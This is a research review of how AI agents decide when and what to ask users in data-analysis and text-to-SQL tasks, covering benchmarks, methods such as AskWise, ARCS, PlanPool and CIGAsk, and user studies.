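A user simulator, a language model that plays the user, answers the agent's questions in two stages. It first decides whether a question concerns a known ambiguity, is another reasonable question about the task, or is one it should refuse, such as a request for the correct SQL. It then writes a reply. For a known ambiguity, it bases the reply on the piece of the query that the annotators recorded. For other reasonable questions, such as how to sort the results, software splits the correct query into parts and the model picks out the relevant one.

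Agents worked in two settings. Under the *protocol* setting, the agent gets the database's structure and the knowledge base at the start. It may then ask questions, one per turn, before it submits a query, and it gets one more try if the query fails. The limit on questions is:

questions allowed = number of ambiguities + patience

Patience is the number of questions the user will tolerate beyond one per ambiguity. Huo and colleagues set it to 3, so the agent can ask up to seven questions in a task with four ambiguities.

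In the *free* setting, the agent decides for itself when to look something up, run a test query, ask the user or submit an answer. Each action has a price: 2 units for a question, 3 for a submission, 1 for a test query, and 0.5 or 1 for a lookup. The agent always sees how much it has left of this budget:

budget = 6 + 2 × number of ambiguities + 2 × patience

With four ambiguities, the budget is 20 units. Four questions use 8 units and one submission for each of the two requests uses another 6, which leaves 6 for everything else.

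### What the 2025 models scored

| Model | First request, protocol | First request, free | Both requests, protocol | Both requests, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 29.2% | 8.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 27.8% | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.0% | 21.0% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 10.3% |
| o3-mini | 24.0% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 8.5% |
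| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.5% | 17.2% | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 22.0% | 13.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

No one seems to have published scores for newer models, so we can infer little from these figures about what current agents can do. The figures also come from only one run of each model.

The better setting depended on the model. On the first request, GPT-5 ranked last under the protocol but first when it could act freely, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better under the protocol. Huo and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this. But acting freely also let an agent submit as many queries as its budget allowed and learn from the feedback each time, whereas the protocol allowed only one retry, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's gain came from choosing when to ask.

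Most of that gain also came from tasks that are not data analysis. In about a third of the tasks, the user wants the agent to manage the database, for instance by creating a table or changing records. GPT-5's success on the first request rose from 25.4% to 58.4% in these tasks. On business-intelligence requests, which are closest to data analysis, it rose only from 9.5% to 15.6%. No model solved more than 19% of these requests in either setting.

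### Poor questions or poor SQL?

GPT-5 surprisingly came last under the protocol, despite doing well on tests without conversation. To find out why, Huo and colleagues gave it the questions and answers that Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini had gathered on the same tasks and had it write the SQL. GPT-5's success rate rose substantially with either model's history. It could write better queries when it had the information it needed, but it had not collected that information itself.

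A review of 50 failed tasks supports this. In over 80% of them, the main cause was that the agent had not resolved every ambiguity. The average task had four ambiguities, but free agents asked only about one question per task. Poor questioning is probably not the whole problem, though. Histories from Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini helped GPT-5, but those two models solved only 22% and 24% of the first requests themselves.

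Several models did better when they were allowed more questions. Huo and colleagues tested this by varying patience from 0 to 7 on a smaller set of 300 tasks. By their standard, a model uses the extra turns well if, given enough of them, it at least matches its own score on the same tasks with no information missing. The benchmark's website, *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), reports that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet met this standard.

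However, asking more questions is not always better. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of general tool-using agents, found that agents asked about as many questions as the task called for when they solved it, and too few or too many when they failed. This is only a correlation, and harder tasks may cause both the failures and the poor questioning.

### How much of the loss does a conversation recover?

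*PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to calculate the share of lost accuracy that a conversation recovers. Its 306 data-preparation tasks are built from weekly exercises for users of Tableau Prep, a visual tool for cleaning and combining tables. A task can have up to 18 ambiguities, and nearly half of all ambiguities concern rules that don't cover every case. Suppose a user wants to charge $5 for fragile items and $3 for orders of $100 or more. The rule leaves open what to charge for a fragile order of $150 or a sturdy one of $50.

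Each model wrote code for the original request without asking, for the same request after questioning a simulated user, and for a rewritten request that left nothing open. The agents could ask up to 2.5 questions per ambiguity. Here are the results for five of the ten models, with approximate figures in the second column:

| Model | Without asking | After asking | Clear request | Loss recovered |
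|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 30% | 54.9% | 85.3% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 53.3% | 74.8% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 60% |
| DevStral 2 | 13% | 33.3% | 44.1% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 16.7% | 39.5% | 14% |

GPT-5.1-Codex may look worse here than it should. Xu and colleagues used it to check whether the rewritten requests were clear enough. This could have raised its score on those requests and so lowered the share it appears to recover.

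Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of questions matters more than their number. GPT-5.1-Codex gained 25 points using about 60% of its question budget, while DevStral 2 used over 95% to gain 20. But DevStral 2 is a weaker coder and had only about 31 points to regain. It regained a larger share of its lost points than GPT-5.1-Codex did, so its many questions may have been worth asking.

Poor questioning held agents back in both PrepBench and BIRD-INTERACT, but in different ways. In BIRD-INTERACT's free setting, agents asked roughly one question for every four ambiguities. In PrepBench, GPT-5.1-Codex asked roughly 1.5 questions per ambiguity and still missed many of them. It scored 51.4, the best of the ten models, on a 0–100 scale that penalizes both missed ambiguities and wasted questions. The models most often overlooked ambiguity about which fields should link two tables, because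 they treated the choice as already settled. Agents probably asked less in BIRD-INTERACT's free setting partly because questions drew on the same budget as queries, whereas PrepBench had a separate stage for questions.

Conversations recover more of the lost accuracy when a request has only one gap. *ABISS* tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on such requests, allowing up to three questions per request. On its BIRD databases, the models answered 20.3% of ambiguous requests correctly without asking questions, 64.6% after a conversation and 72.4% when given the user's meaning from the start. The conversations therefore recovered about 85% of the accuracy lost to ambiguity.

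The models achieved that result when the test labelled each request with the kind of ambiguity it contained. When they had to work out the label themselves, they answered 53.7% correctly. They mistook about half of the ambiguous requests for clear ones and then seldom asked for clarification. Claude Haiku 5.5 asked in 3.0% of the conversations where it made this mistake, but in 59.6% of conversations about the same requests when the test supplied the right label.

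Models in *ABISS* used relevant replies well but rarely recovered from a bad first question. After a relevant reply, a model's accuracy was on average within three points of its accuracy when given the intended meaning in advance. When the first question was about a side issue, such as how to sort the results, a relevant reply came later in only 7% of cases, compared with 17% when the first question was irrelevant.

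The number of gaps in a task doesn't fully explain how much of the loss agents recover. Tasks in both HiL-Bench and PrepBench can have several gaps, yet most models recovered a larger share of the loss in PrepBench than GPT-5.4 did in HiL-Bench. Guessing almost never worked in HiL-Bench, whereas GPT-5.1-Codex got about 30% of the PrepBench tasks right without asking any questions. An agent that often guesses right can miss some ambiguities and still do well.

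In most of these tests, people inserted or selected the gaps. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) wanted gaps that arise naturally, so in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* they built ConDABench, 1,420 problems drawn from 338 published analyses, such as data journalism, notebooks and scientific papers. One problem concerns the correlation between the budgets and ratings of low-budget horror films. The article reports −0.1259 but doesn't define "low-budget", so an agent has to ask or guess. Newer models solved more problems overall, but they were not necessarily better at those that needed a long exchange.

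Conversation can also hurt performance. *RealCLI* (2026) compared how command-line agents performed when they had complete instructions and when they had to interact. The overall pass rates differed by only 0.6 percentage points, but 36.5% of the paired trials had different results. With interaction, 17.9% changed from fail to pass and 18.5% from pass to fail. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but the similar pass rates do not show that interaction had no effect on individual tasks.

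### Requests that have no answer

Sometimes no clarification can help because the database lacks the information. In one example from *ABISS*, a user asks a university database for the engineering department's administrative staff, but the database has no data on staff. A good agent should explain what is missing instead of writing a query. On the BIRD databases, the ten models gave an acceptable explanation for 82.4% of unanswerable requests but correctly answered only 53.7% of ambiguous ones. A missing table may be easier to detect than a second meaning of a word.

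Requests are harder when they combine several problems. *CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026) took clear text-to-SQL requests and replaced up to two terms in each. Some of the new terms could refer to several columns or values in the database, and others matched nothing. GPT-5 generated the requests, and other models checked them. This produced 9,879 single requests and 19,269 conversations, in which the user's replies may be helpful, partly helpful or useless. When people checked 448 items, most categories were 94–100% accurate, and the worst was 81.2%.

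Sarwar and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5, to list every valid query for an ambiguous request. The models often found one valid query but missed others, and they did much worse when a request had more than one problem. Systems also often detected that a request was ambiguous without identifying which columns made it ambiguous. Such an agent might ask a question, but probably about the wrong thing, as GPT-5.1-Codex often did in PrepBench.

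This seems to conflict with *ABISS*, where models overlooked half of the ambiguous requests but usually named the right kind of ambiguity once they noticed it. The tests measured different things. Sarwar and colleagues measured detection with AmbiSQL, a tool made for finding ambiguity, on requests that all contained a problem, so a tool that flags almost everything would do well. The models in *ABISS* had to separate ambiguous requests from clear and unanswerable ones. Naming a kind of ambiguity is also easier than finding the exact columns involved.

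### Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

All these results depend on the model that plays the user. Huo and colleagues compared their two-stage simulator with a simpler single-prompt one on 2,100 questions that annotators had sorted by how the simulator should respond. The simpler version handled 88–92% of legitimate questions properly but often answered questions it should have refused, such as requests for the correct SQL. The table shows how often language models judged each version to have failed on the questions that called for a refusal.

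| Model playing the user | Single prompt | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 2.7% |

Such replies are a form of oracle leakage. How much they inflate scores depends on how often agents make such requests, which can't be determined from the 2,100 questions.

Huo and colleagues also had human experts play the user for all seven models on 100 tasks, and compared the models' success rates with those from the simulators. The correlation was 0.84 for the two-stage simulator built on GPT-4o and 0.61 for the single-prompt version. With Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of success rates rise and fall together perfectly.

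These correlations are uncertain because each rests on only seven pairs of scores. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 runs from about 0.24 to 0.98, which includes the simple simulator's 0.61. A high correlation also shows only that models tend to rank similarly with experts and simulators, not that a model would succeed as often with a person. The experts were also playing a role rather than asking questions of their own.

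To check the simulated user in *ABISS*, people reviewed 220 of its turns. They agreed with its judgement of whether a question was relevant in 94.6% of turns, after weighting, and found no replies that leaked SQL. The study also found that when Qwen3.5 both wrote all the questions and played the user, its own score rose and those of two other models fell. A further run traced this bias to the questions, so checking the simulated user alone would not have revealed it.

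Simulated users also tend to know exactly what they want. In ConDABench, the simulated user takes its answers from code that reproduces an article's published result, such as a program that defines a low-budget film as one costing less than $1 million. Dutta and colleagues had one language model write this code and another compare its output with the published answer, repeating the process until the two matched. Human experts found that 92.7% of 275 sampled problems needed no correction. Still, more than one definition of "low-budget" might lead to much the same correlation, and the article's writer may have meant a different one. An agent that chose another reasonable limit could then lose marks.

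Huo and colleagues acknowledge that a real user may have only a vague goal. Of these tests, CLARITY comes closest to simulating such a user, because it includes user replies that are partly helpful or useless. However, its conversations are written in advance, so they can show how well a model handles a bad answer but not whether it would ask a better question next.

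## How can an agent decide when to ask and what to ask?

An agent should ask a clarifying question when the loss it expects to avoid outweighs the burden of asking. This rule depends on the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and agents estimate this badly. Three methods from autumn 2026 rely less on that estimate. AskWise runs the competing queries to check whether a question could change the answer. ARCS turns each ambiguity into a choice that takes the user little effort, and PlanPool stops the agent from submitting a query while any of its planned questions is still open. In tests with simulated users, AskWise and ARCS mainly reduced the user's work, while PlanPool made the agent ask about more of the missing information.

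### What a question is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong answer costs 10 units and a question costs 1. Suppose also that 10% of replies still leave the agent with the wrong reading. Asking then costs 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units on average. If the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, answering without asking costs 10p. Asking therefore pays only if the guess is wrong more than 20% of the time. In general:

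ask if p > r + c / L

Here r is the share of replies that leave the agent with the wrong reading, c is the penalty for asking a question, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer.

The threshold for asking depends on the stakes. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 100 units, the agent should ask whenever p is above 11%. If the penalty is only 2 units, it should ask only when p is above 60%. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" is therefore right for only one set of stakes. To account for this, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents weigh the expected gain from each question against the effort it demands of the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with gains of up to 1.36 utility points when questions demanded a lot of effort.

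The rule fails when the agent's estimate of p is poor. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, 20 of them ambiguous, and guesses wrong on 60% of the ambiguous ones and none of the clear ones. With the values above, never asking leads to a loss of 20 × 0.6 × 10 = 120 units. Asking about every request also loses 120, because the 20 ambiguous requests lose 2 units each and the 80 clear ones lose 1 each. Asking only about the ambiguous requests loses 40. In this example, asking helps only if the agent can tell ambiguous requests from clear ones, and most of the agents tested by Stoisser and colleagues did this badly.

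An agent also has to choose what to ask, and the most informative question isn't always the most useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive can help the agent choose between them, while asking which airline the user prefers only reveals something about the user. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns this idea into a test in which a solver computes how much each missing fact could change the best decision, so no person has to judge whether a question was worth asking.

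### Which missing details matter?

*LHAW* measures the importance of a missing detail by experiment. A language model deletes one or two details from a task, and agents then attempt the shortened version several times. The results put the missing information into one of three classes:

- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt fails.
- **Divergent:** some attempts succeed, but the results vary.
- **Benign:** every attempt succeeds, because the agent can infer what is missing.

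Deleting part of a task sometimes creates a different task that is still clear. If "find all users between the ages of 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", the agent has nothing to ask about, so the researchers filtered such cases out of the test.

The table shows results on 100 tool-use tasks. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Each arrow goes from the agent's result when working alone to its result when it can ask a simulated user questions.

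| Class | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 14% → 70% | 14% → 76% |
| Divergent | 30 | 73% → 77% | 53% → 63% |
| Benign | 20 | 90% → 100% | 95% → 85% |

Almost all the benefit of asking comes from the outcome-critical tasks. Scores without asking are low there partly because tasks were put in that class when agents failed them, but this doesn't determine how much the scores recover when agents ask. The changes in the benign class amount to two tasks each and may be chance. The classes also depend on which agents attempted the tasks, and a stronger agent might infer details that these could not.

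Agents differ in how much they gain from each question. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on these tasks by asking questions, but Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 only 0.07, because GPT-5.2 asked far more. A judge model found needless questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any questions. The most common fault across models was packing several questions into one.

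To measure how agents respond to the downsides of asking, the same study added a note about the user to Sonnet's prompt. Progress is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent completed.

| User described in the prompt | Questions in 300 runs | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody to ask | 0 | 39.3% |
| Busy executive, to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
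| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

The 124 questions to the executive raised progress by about 0.13 points each. Describing the user as the waiting supervisor, rather than giving no description, led to 80 more questions, which raised progress by only about 0.03 points each. Sonnet was evidently able to pick out the more useful questions to some extent, and a sentence about the user's time was enough to make it more selective. But *LHAW* measures the value of questions and the burden of asking them separately, and leaves a rule that combines them to future work.

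### AskWise: run the queries before asking

Before asking a question, a data-analysis agent can often test whether it matters by running the query under each interpretation of the request. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) illustrates this with a request for total revenue. The database holds three completed orders, worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order with no amount on record. The agent doesn't know whether pending orders count or what this one is worth.

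| Reading | Pending order worth $0 | Pending order worth $50 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | $100 | $150 |
| Completed orders only | $100 | $100 |

AskWise works through such a table as follows:

1. It lists every combination of a reading and a possible correction to the data.
2. It runs the query for one combination at a time and stores the result.
3. When two combinations differ in only one choice and give different answers, it asks the user about that choice.
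4. It discards the combinations that the reply rules out.
5. It answers once it has run every remaining combination and they all agree.

If the user says that only completed orders count, both remaining combinations give $100, so the agent doesn't need to ask about the missing amount. The third step compares combinations that differ in a single choice so that the cause of any difference is clear. If the agent instead compared all orders with the missing amount set to $50 against completed orders with it set to $0, the totals would differ, but either choice could be the cause.

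Liang and colleagues tested this on 120 invented sales tasks. Each task had four open choices, one about the user's intent and three about duplicate records, which makes 16 combinations. They ran each method on every task 16 times, treating a different combination as correct each time, for 1,920 runs per method.

| Method | Wrong answers | Questions per run | Queries run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30% | 0 | 1 |
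| Ask about all four choices | 0% | 4 | 1 |
| AskWise, asking as soon as a choice matters | 0% | 0.84 | 13.2 |
| AskWise, waiting to identify the best question | 0% | 0.81 | 13.8 |

When the system asked about everything, 79% of its questions could not have affected the answer. AskWise avoided these by running more queries, which is worthwhile if queries are fast and the user's time is valuable. Waiting to identify the best question saved only one question per 40 runs.

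In a comparison on 300 development tasks, about five-sixths of the reduction in questions came from knowing when to stop. With all the query results available, asking in a fixed order and stopping once the remaining answers agreed cut the number of questions from 4 to 2.19. Choosing the order well cut it further to 1.81, almost the theoretical minimum.

The accuracy was perfect because the simulated user always told the truth and the list of combinations always included the right one. AskWise can't ask about a reading that isn't on the list. In a separate test, two language models wrote their own candidate queries for 155 ambiguous questions, and about 30% of the reference answers were missing from their lists.

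AskWise also differs from AIR, a similar system that Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Probing Ambiguity*. AIR runs the competing readings on the current data and asks about those that give different results. Liang and colleagues object that two readings may give the same result only by accident. They took 1,206 pairs of competing queries from an existing test set and swapped two values in one column of each database. In 424 pairs, the queries gave the same result before the swap and different results afterwards. Accidental agreement matters most if the data may contain errors, or if a company saves the query and runs it again later.

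### ARCS: make each question easier to answer

Lowering the cost of a question makes more questions worth asking. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, do this by replacing the conversation with a panel of choices. Their system works in three steps:

1. An agent reads the database's structure and lists each ambiguous point in the request, along with its possible meanings. For vague amounts, such as a "high" transaction value, it creates an adjustable number instead.
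2. The user picks a meaning for each point from a multiple-choice list and sets each number with a slider. They can also reject a point that isn't really ambiguous.
3. A second agent writes the query for that combination. The user sees the result and can change a choice to compare.

One request in the test is "Report the total revenue for each nation in 1995." Revenue may be before or after discounts, and may include or exclude returned items. The nation may be the customer's or the supplier's, and the year may refer to the order date, the date of receipt or other dates. These choices produce at least 32 readings, but the user has to make only four selections to specify one.

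ARCS is also the name of the test set, which has 311 tasks based on 101 questions about six existing databases. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and Hu and colleagues selected the realistic ones and wrote out every valid reading, which took about two and a half hours per question. A system may put free-text, multiple-choice or value questions to the simulated user. This allowed a comparison of several ways of asking, all with the model o4-mini:

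| Way of asking | Correct answers | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, at most 1 question | 31.5% | 20 |
| Conversation, at most 3 questions | 39.6% | 27 |
| Conversation, at most 5 questions | 39.9% | 31 |
| Conversation, no limit | 43.7% | 34 |
| One list of complete readings | 28.9% | 39 |
| Panel with separate choices | 42.4% | 18 |

The panel was about as accurate as an unlimited conversation and took roughly half the effort. Effort was measured as the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the simulated user wrote, plus a tenth of the number it read. That formula favours the panel, which replaces writing with reading, and a different weight would change the size of the difference. But eight people who tried both systems also rated the panel as less effort, at 2.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.5 for the conversation.

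The panel seems to work because it splits the request into separate points. A list of complete interpretations did about as well as the panel when a request had one ambiguity, but much worse when it had several. Describing the types of ambiguity to the model mattered less. It raised o4-mini's accuracy from 42.4% to 46.3%, while GPT-4.1's fell slightly. On AMBROSIA, an older test set built around three fixed types of ambiguity, similar descriptions raised o4-mini's score from 52% to 80%. Such descriptions may therefore appear more useful in tests with artificial ambiguities than they would be in practice.

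Finding the ambiguities is still the main difficulty. GPT-6 Sol wrote a correct query for 74.6% of tasks when it was given the right reading, but for only 51.8% when it had to find the ambiguities itself. The older GPT-5 did better overall, at 57.9%. It found every ambiguity and every valid meaning in 59% of tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-6 Sol, but every list it produced also included false ambiguities. These did little harm to accuracy because the simulated user could reject them, though a real user might lose patience with a panel full of them.

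### PlanPool: make the agent ask what it planned to ask

Agents sometimes identify a useful question and then don't ask it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) told an agent to explore the database, write a ranked list of questions and then ask them. On one set of tasks, it planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3. After a few replies, it often became confident enough to write the query and skipped the remaining questions.

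PlanPool moves the list out of the conversation and into software that the agent can't ignore:

1. The agent explores the database and puts its ranked questions into a pool.
2. It takes the top question from the pool and asks the user. It has no other way to ask.
3. After each reply, it may drop questions that no longer matter or add new ones.
4. The software accepts the final query only when the pool is empty.

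For a BIRD-INTERACT request like the earlier one about artifacts that need urgent care, the agent started with five questions, including which score to rank by and how to calculate one component of a possible score. The user chose a simpler score, so the agent dropped the question about the component. A later reply showed that the simpler score had its own formula, so the agent added a question about the formula.

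Li and colleagues tested the method with Claude Opus 4.8 and a simulated user designed like the one in BIRD-INTERACT. They used two sets of tasks from that benchmark and one adapted from Spider. From BIRD-INTERACT they kept only tasks that the agent could solve once it had all the missing details, so that failures would mostly reflect poor questioning. Each cell shows the share of correct answers, the average number of questions, and the share of known ambiguities that the agent asked about.

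| Tasks | Agent asks freely | Prompt to plan questions | PlanPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-Lite (171) | 74.3% / 2.3 / 73.9% | 79.5% / 3.3 / 80.8% | 81.3% / 4.2 / 87.5% |
| BIRD-Full (225) | 67.1% / 2.0 / 68.6% | 69.8% / 2.9 / 78.8% | 67.1% / 3.6 / 84.6% |
| Spider (297) | 73.4% / 1.9 / 87.4% | 75.4% / 2.2 / 93.2% | 76.1% / 2.5 / 94.3% |

The middle column is an ablation that keeps the plan but removes the enforcement. On BIRD-Lite, planning accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, and enforcement adds only 1.8 points, or three tasks. Enforcement contributes about half of the improvement in coverage. On BIRD-Full, PlanPool was no more accurate than an agent that asked freely, even though it asked 1.6 more questions per task.

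Li and colleagues argue that coverage matters even when accuracy doesn't rise, because an agent may reach the right answer through a lucky assumption. On BIRD-Full, the agent answered correctly but never raised at least one ambiguity in 35.6% of tasks with free asking, compared with 19.1% with PlanPool. These missed ambiguities matter to someone who wants to check the answer or reuse the query, even if they make no immediate difference to a user who receives the right number.

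On BIRD-Lite, PlanPool asked 1.9 more questions than the free agent and was 7 points more accurate. By the rule at the start of this section, the extra questions are worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least 27 times as bad as having to answer a question, which is plausible for a budget figure but not for a casual query. In another experiment, Li and colleagues told the agent to ask ten questions, and accuracy rose to 88.9%. That took about 5 more questions than PlanPool and added less than 8 points, so a wrong answer would have to be about 70 times as bad as a question to justify them. Many of the later questions were about minor issues or things the user couldn't answer.

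When the agent received all of the database's table structures, column descriptions and definitions at the start, it asked fewer questions on all three sets of tasks, and its accuracy fell by about 4 to 5 points.

### Can training teach an agent when to ask?

Training can improve a model's judgment of when to ask, at least in small models. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a method called CIGAsk to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists one for 2018 and another for 2019. GPT-4o played the user and was told the intended year.

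CIGAsk uses reinforcement learning, which means that the model tries different responses and receives rewards for the good ones. Apart from a reward for the final answer, it has two parts. The reward for *when* to ask is 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and −0.3 for either kind of mistake. Answering a clear question without asking earns nothing extra. The reward for *how* to ask depends on how much the user's reply helps:

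information gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities, so the standard doesn't shift as the model learns. The table compares the result with other versions of the same model. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | F1 |
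|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Always asks first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Prompt lets it choose | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Trained on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

With a prompt alone, the model asked more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones. Training it to imitate example conversations improved its answers but didn't teach it to ask. Without the reward for when to ask, the model missed many more ambiguous questions, and without the reward for how to ask, its answers were worse after it received a reply.

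At these rates, about 60% of the model's clarifying questions with CIGAsk would still be about requests that were already clear, because only 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. The method also needs training data in which someone has labelled each question as ambiguous or clear, and few companies have such data for their own databases.

Training can also teach a model to answer several readings at once, so the user doesn't have to answer a question first. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) presents IntentRL, a model trained to do this. On ambiguous text-to-SQL questions from AMBROSIA, it found 82.4% of the valid readings, and 77.5% of the readings it gave were valid. But Yin and colleagues found that its performance fell by about 20% when it was given only the database's structure and not its contents, compared with about 7% for AIR, which needs no training.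 AIR then scored higher, with an F1 of 0.68 compared with 0.62.

CLEAT comes closest to learning the value-of-asking rule. During training, it continues a half-finished task several times, with and without a particular question. The difference in average results is the value of that question to that agent. This value is about zero if the agent ignores the reply, and it can be negative if the agent misuses it. A small additional model learns to predict the value, and the system asks the best available question only if its predicted value is above zero. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, which included travel planning and customer service but not data analysis. The value of a question also changed as the agent improved. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the predictions during training, scores fell in all six settings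 where they tried it.

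## What happens when the questions go to real people?

Clarifying questions help real users but also make them less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who had answered an AI assistant's questions were more satisfied with it, but they also accepted 52% of its faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for people who had answered none. In *Dango*, the closest test to data analysis, Chen, Case and colleagues (2025) found that questions cut the time people needed to clean up tables by about a third.

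Most of the evidence on clarifying questions comes from oracles and simulated users, so tests with real people matter. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) had people in four countries complete tasks with an AI agent and concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

### People check less after answering questions

Zheng and colleagues recruited 180 people online to make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half of them answered two multiple-choice questions before each recommendation, and the other half got recommendations straight away. Each person worked through three scenarios.

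Each scenario had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a preference that the request left open. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the request didn't specify whether the participant wanted to install it themselves. Each participant saw three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, a faulty recommendation might be a lock that the participant could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

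| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so a survey about trust alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

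Some of the extra acceptance is a good sign, because the recommendations matched preferences that people had just stated. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% to 11% of cases. But people got no better at telling correct recommendations from faulty ones. Acceptance rates for the two differed by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

People were most likely to miss a fault when it was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault there, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, which their experiment can't separate. Answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, or people may read a paragraph less closely when it visibly follows their own choice. If the same happens in data analysis, a sales manager who has told the agent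 which quarter they mean may be less likely to notice that a month is missing from that quarter's data.

In the experiment, two-thirds of the recommendations were faulty whether or not the assistant had asked questions. In practice, good questions should reduce that share. At the acceptance rates above, users will accept fewer faulty answers overall only if questions prevent more than a quarter of them (39 / 52 = 0.75). The questions in Ambig-DS prevented well over a quarter of wrong targets. But after answering questions, users might be more likely to overlook errors that questions can't prevent, such as a bad join.

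Mistakes in data analysis may also be harder to spot than the ones in this experiment. Participants could find every fault by comparing the recommendation with a short list of requirements on the same screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a fault of this kind, but only one found a factual error that required checking a source. A wrong total from a database is more like the factual error. But the participants had nothing personal at stake, and someone preparing a real budget might check more carefully.

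### Experts' answers improved the advice, mostly on constraints

In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) used 30 invented business decisions, each containing three ambiguities. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about each decision, and three management academics answered the questions for ten decisions each, with guidance from the researchers. Gemini then recommended a course of action for three versions of each decision: the original, one with two ambiguities resolved, and one with all three resolved.

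Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the recommendations from 1 to 5. The average score for following the task's constraints rose from 3.15 for the original tasks to 4.53 for the fully clarified ones. Scores for reasoning quality and for whether an executive would agree also rose significantly.

Some of the gain in following constraints comes from the task stating them more precisely, which makes them easier to follow. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a different decision. In one example, a company had to decide how to launch an AI companion that made some users emotionally dependent. Gemini recommended limits and warnings both before and after clarification, though its later answer gave firmer reasons and a 30-day deadline.

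The model's scores for how practical the advice was did not change significantly. Ozturk Birim and colleagues warn that advice based on guesses can therefore look as ready to use as advice based on facts. This is plausible, but practicality was the weakest of the four scores. When 16 managers rated a sample of the recommendations, the model's practicality scores did not reliably match theirs.

### Questions before a data-wrangling task

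Dango is a tool that writes scripts to clean and rearrange tables. Chen and colleagues tested three versions of it with 38 university students, whose programming experience ranged from none to more than five years. In the basic version, users described what they wanted in a chat or demonstrated it on the table. The second version also explained the script step by step and let users edit the steps. The third was the same as the second, except that it also asked multiple-choice questions whenever a request seemed unclear. Each student did three of seven tasks, one with each version.

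| Measure | Basic | With editable steps | With editable steps and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | about 6 min 20 s | about 5 min 10 s | 3 min 30 s |
| First script was wrong | 57% | 49% | 34% |
| Average attempts | 2.00 | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Confidence in the script (1–7) | 5.31 | 6.18 | 6.34 |

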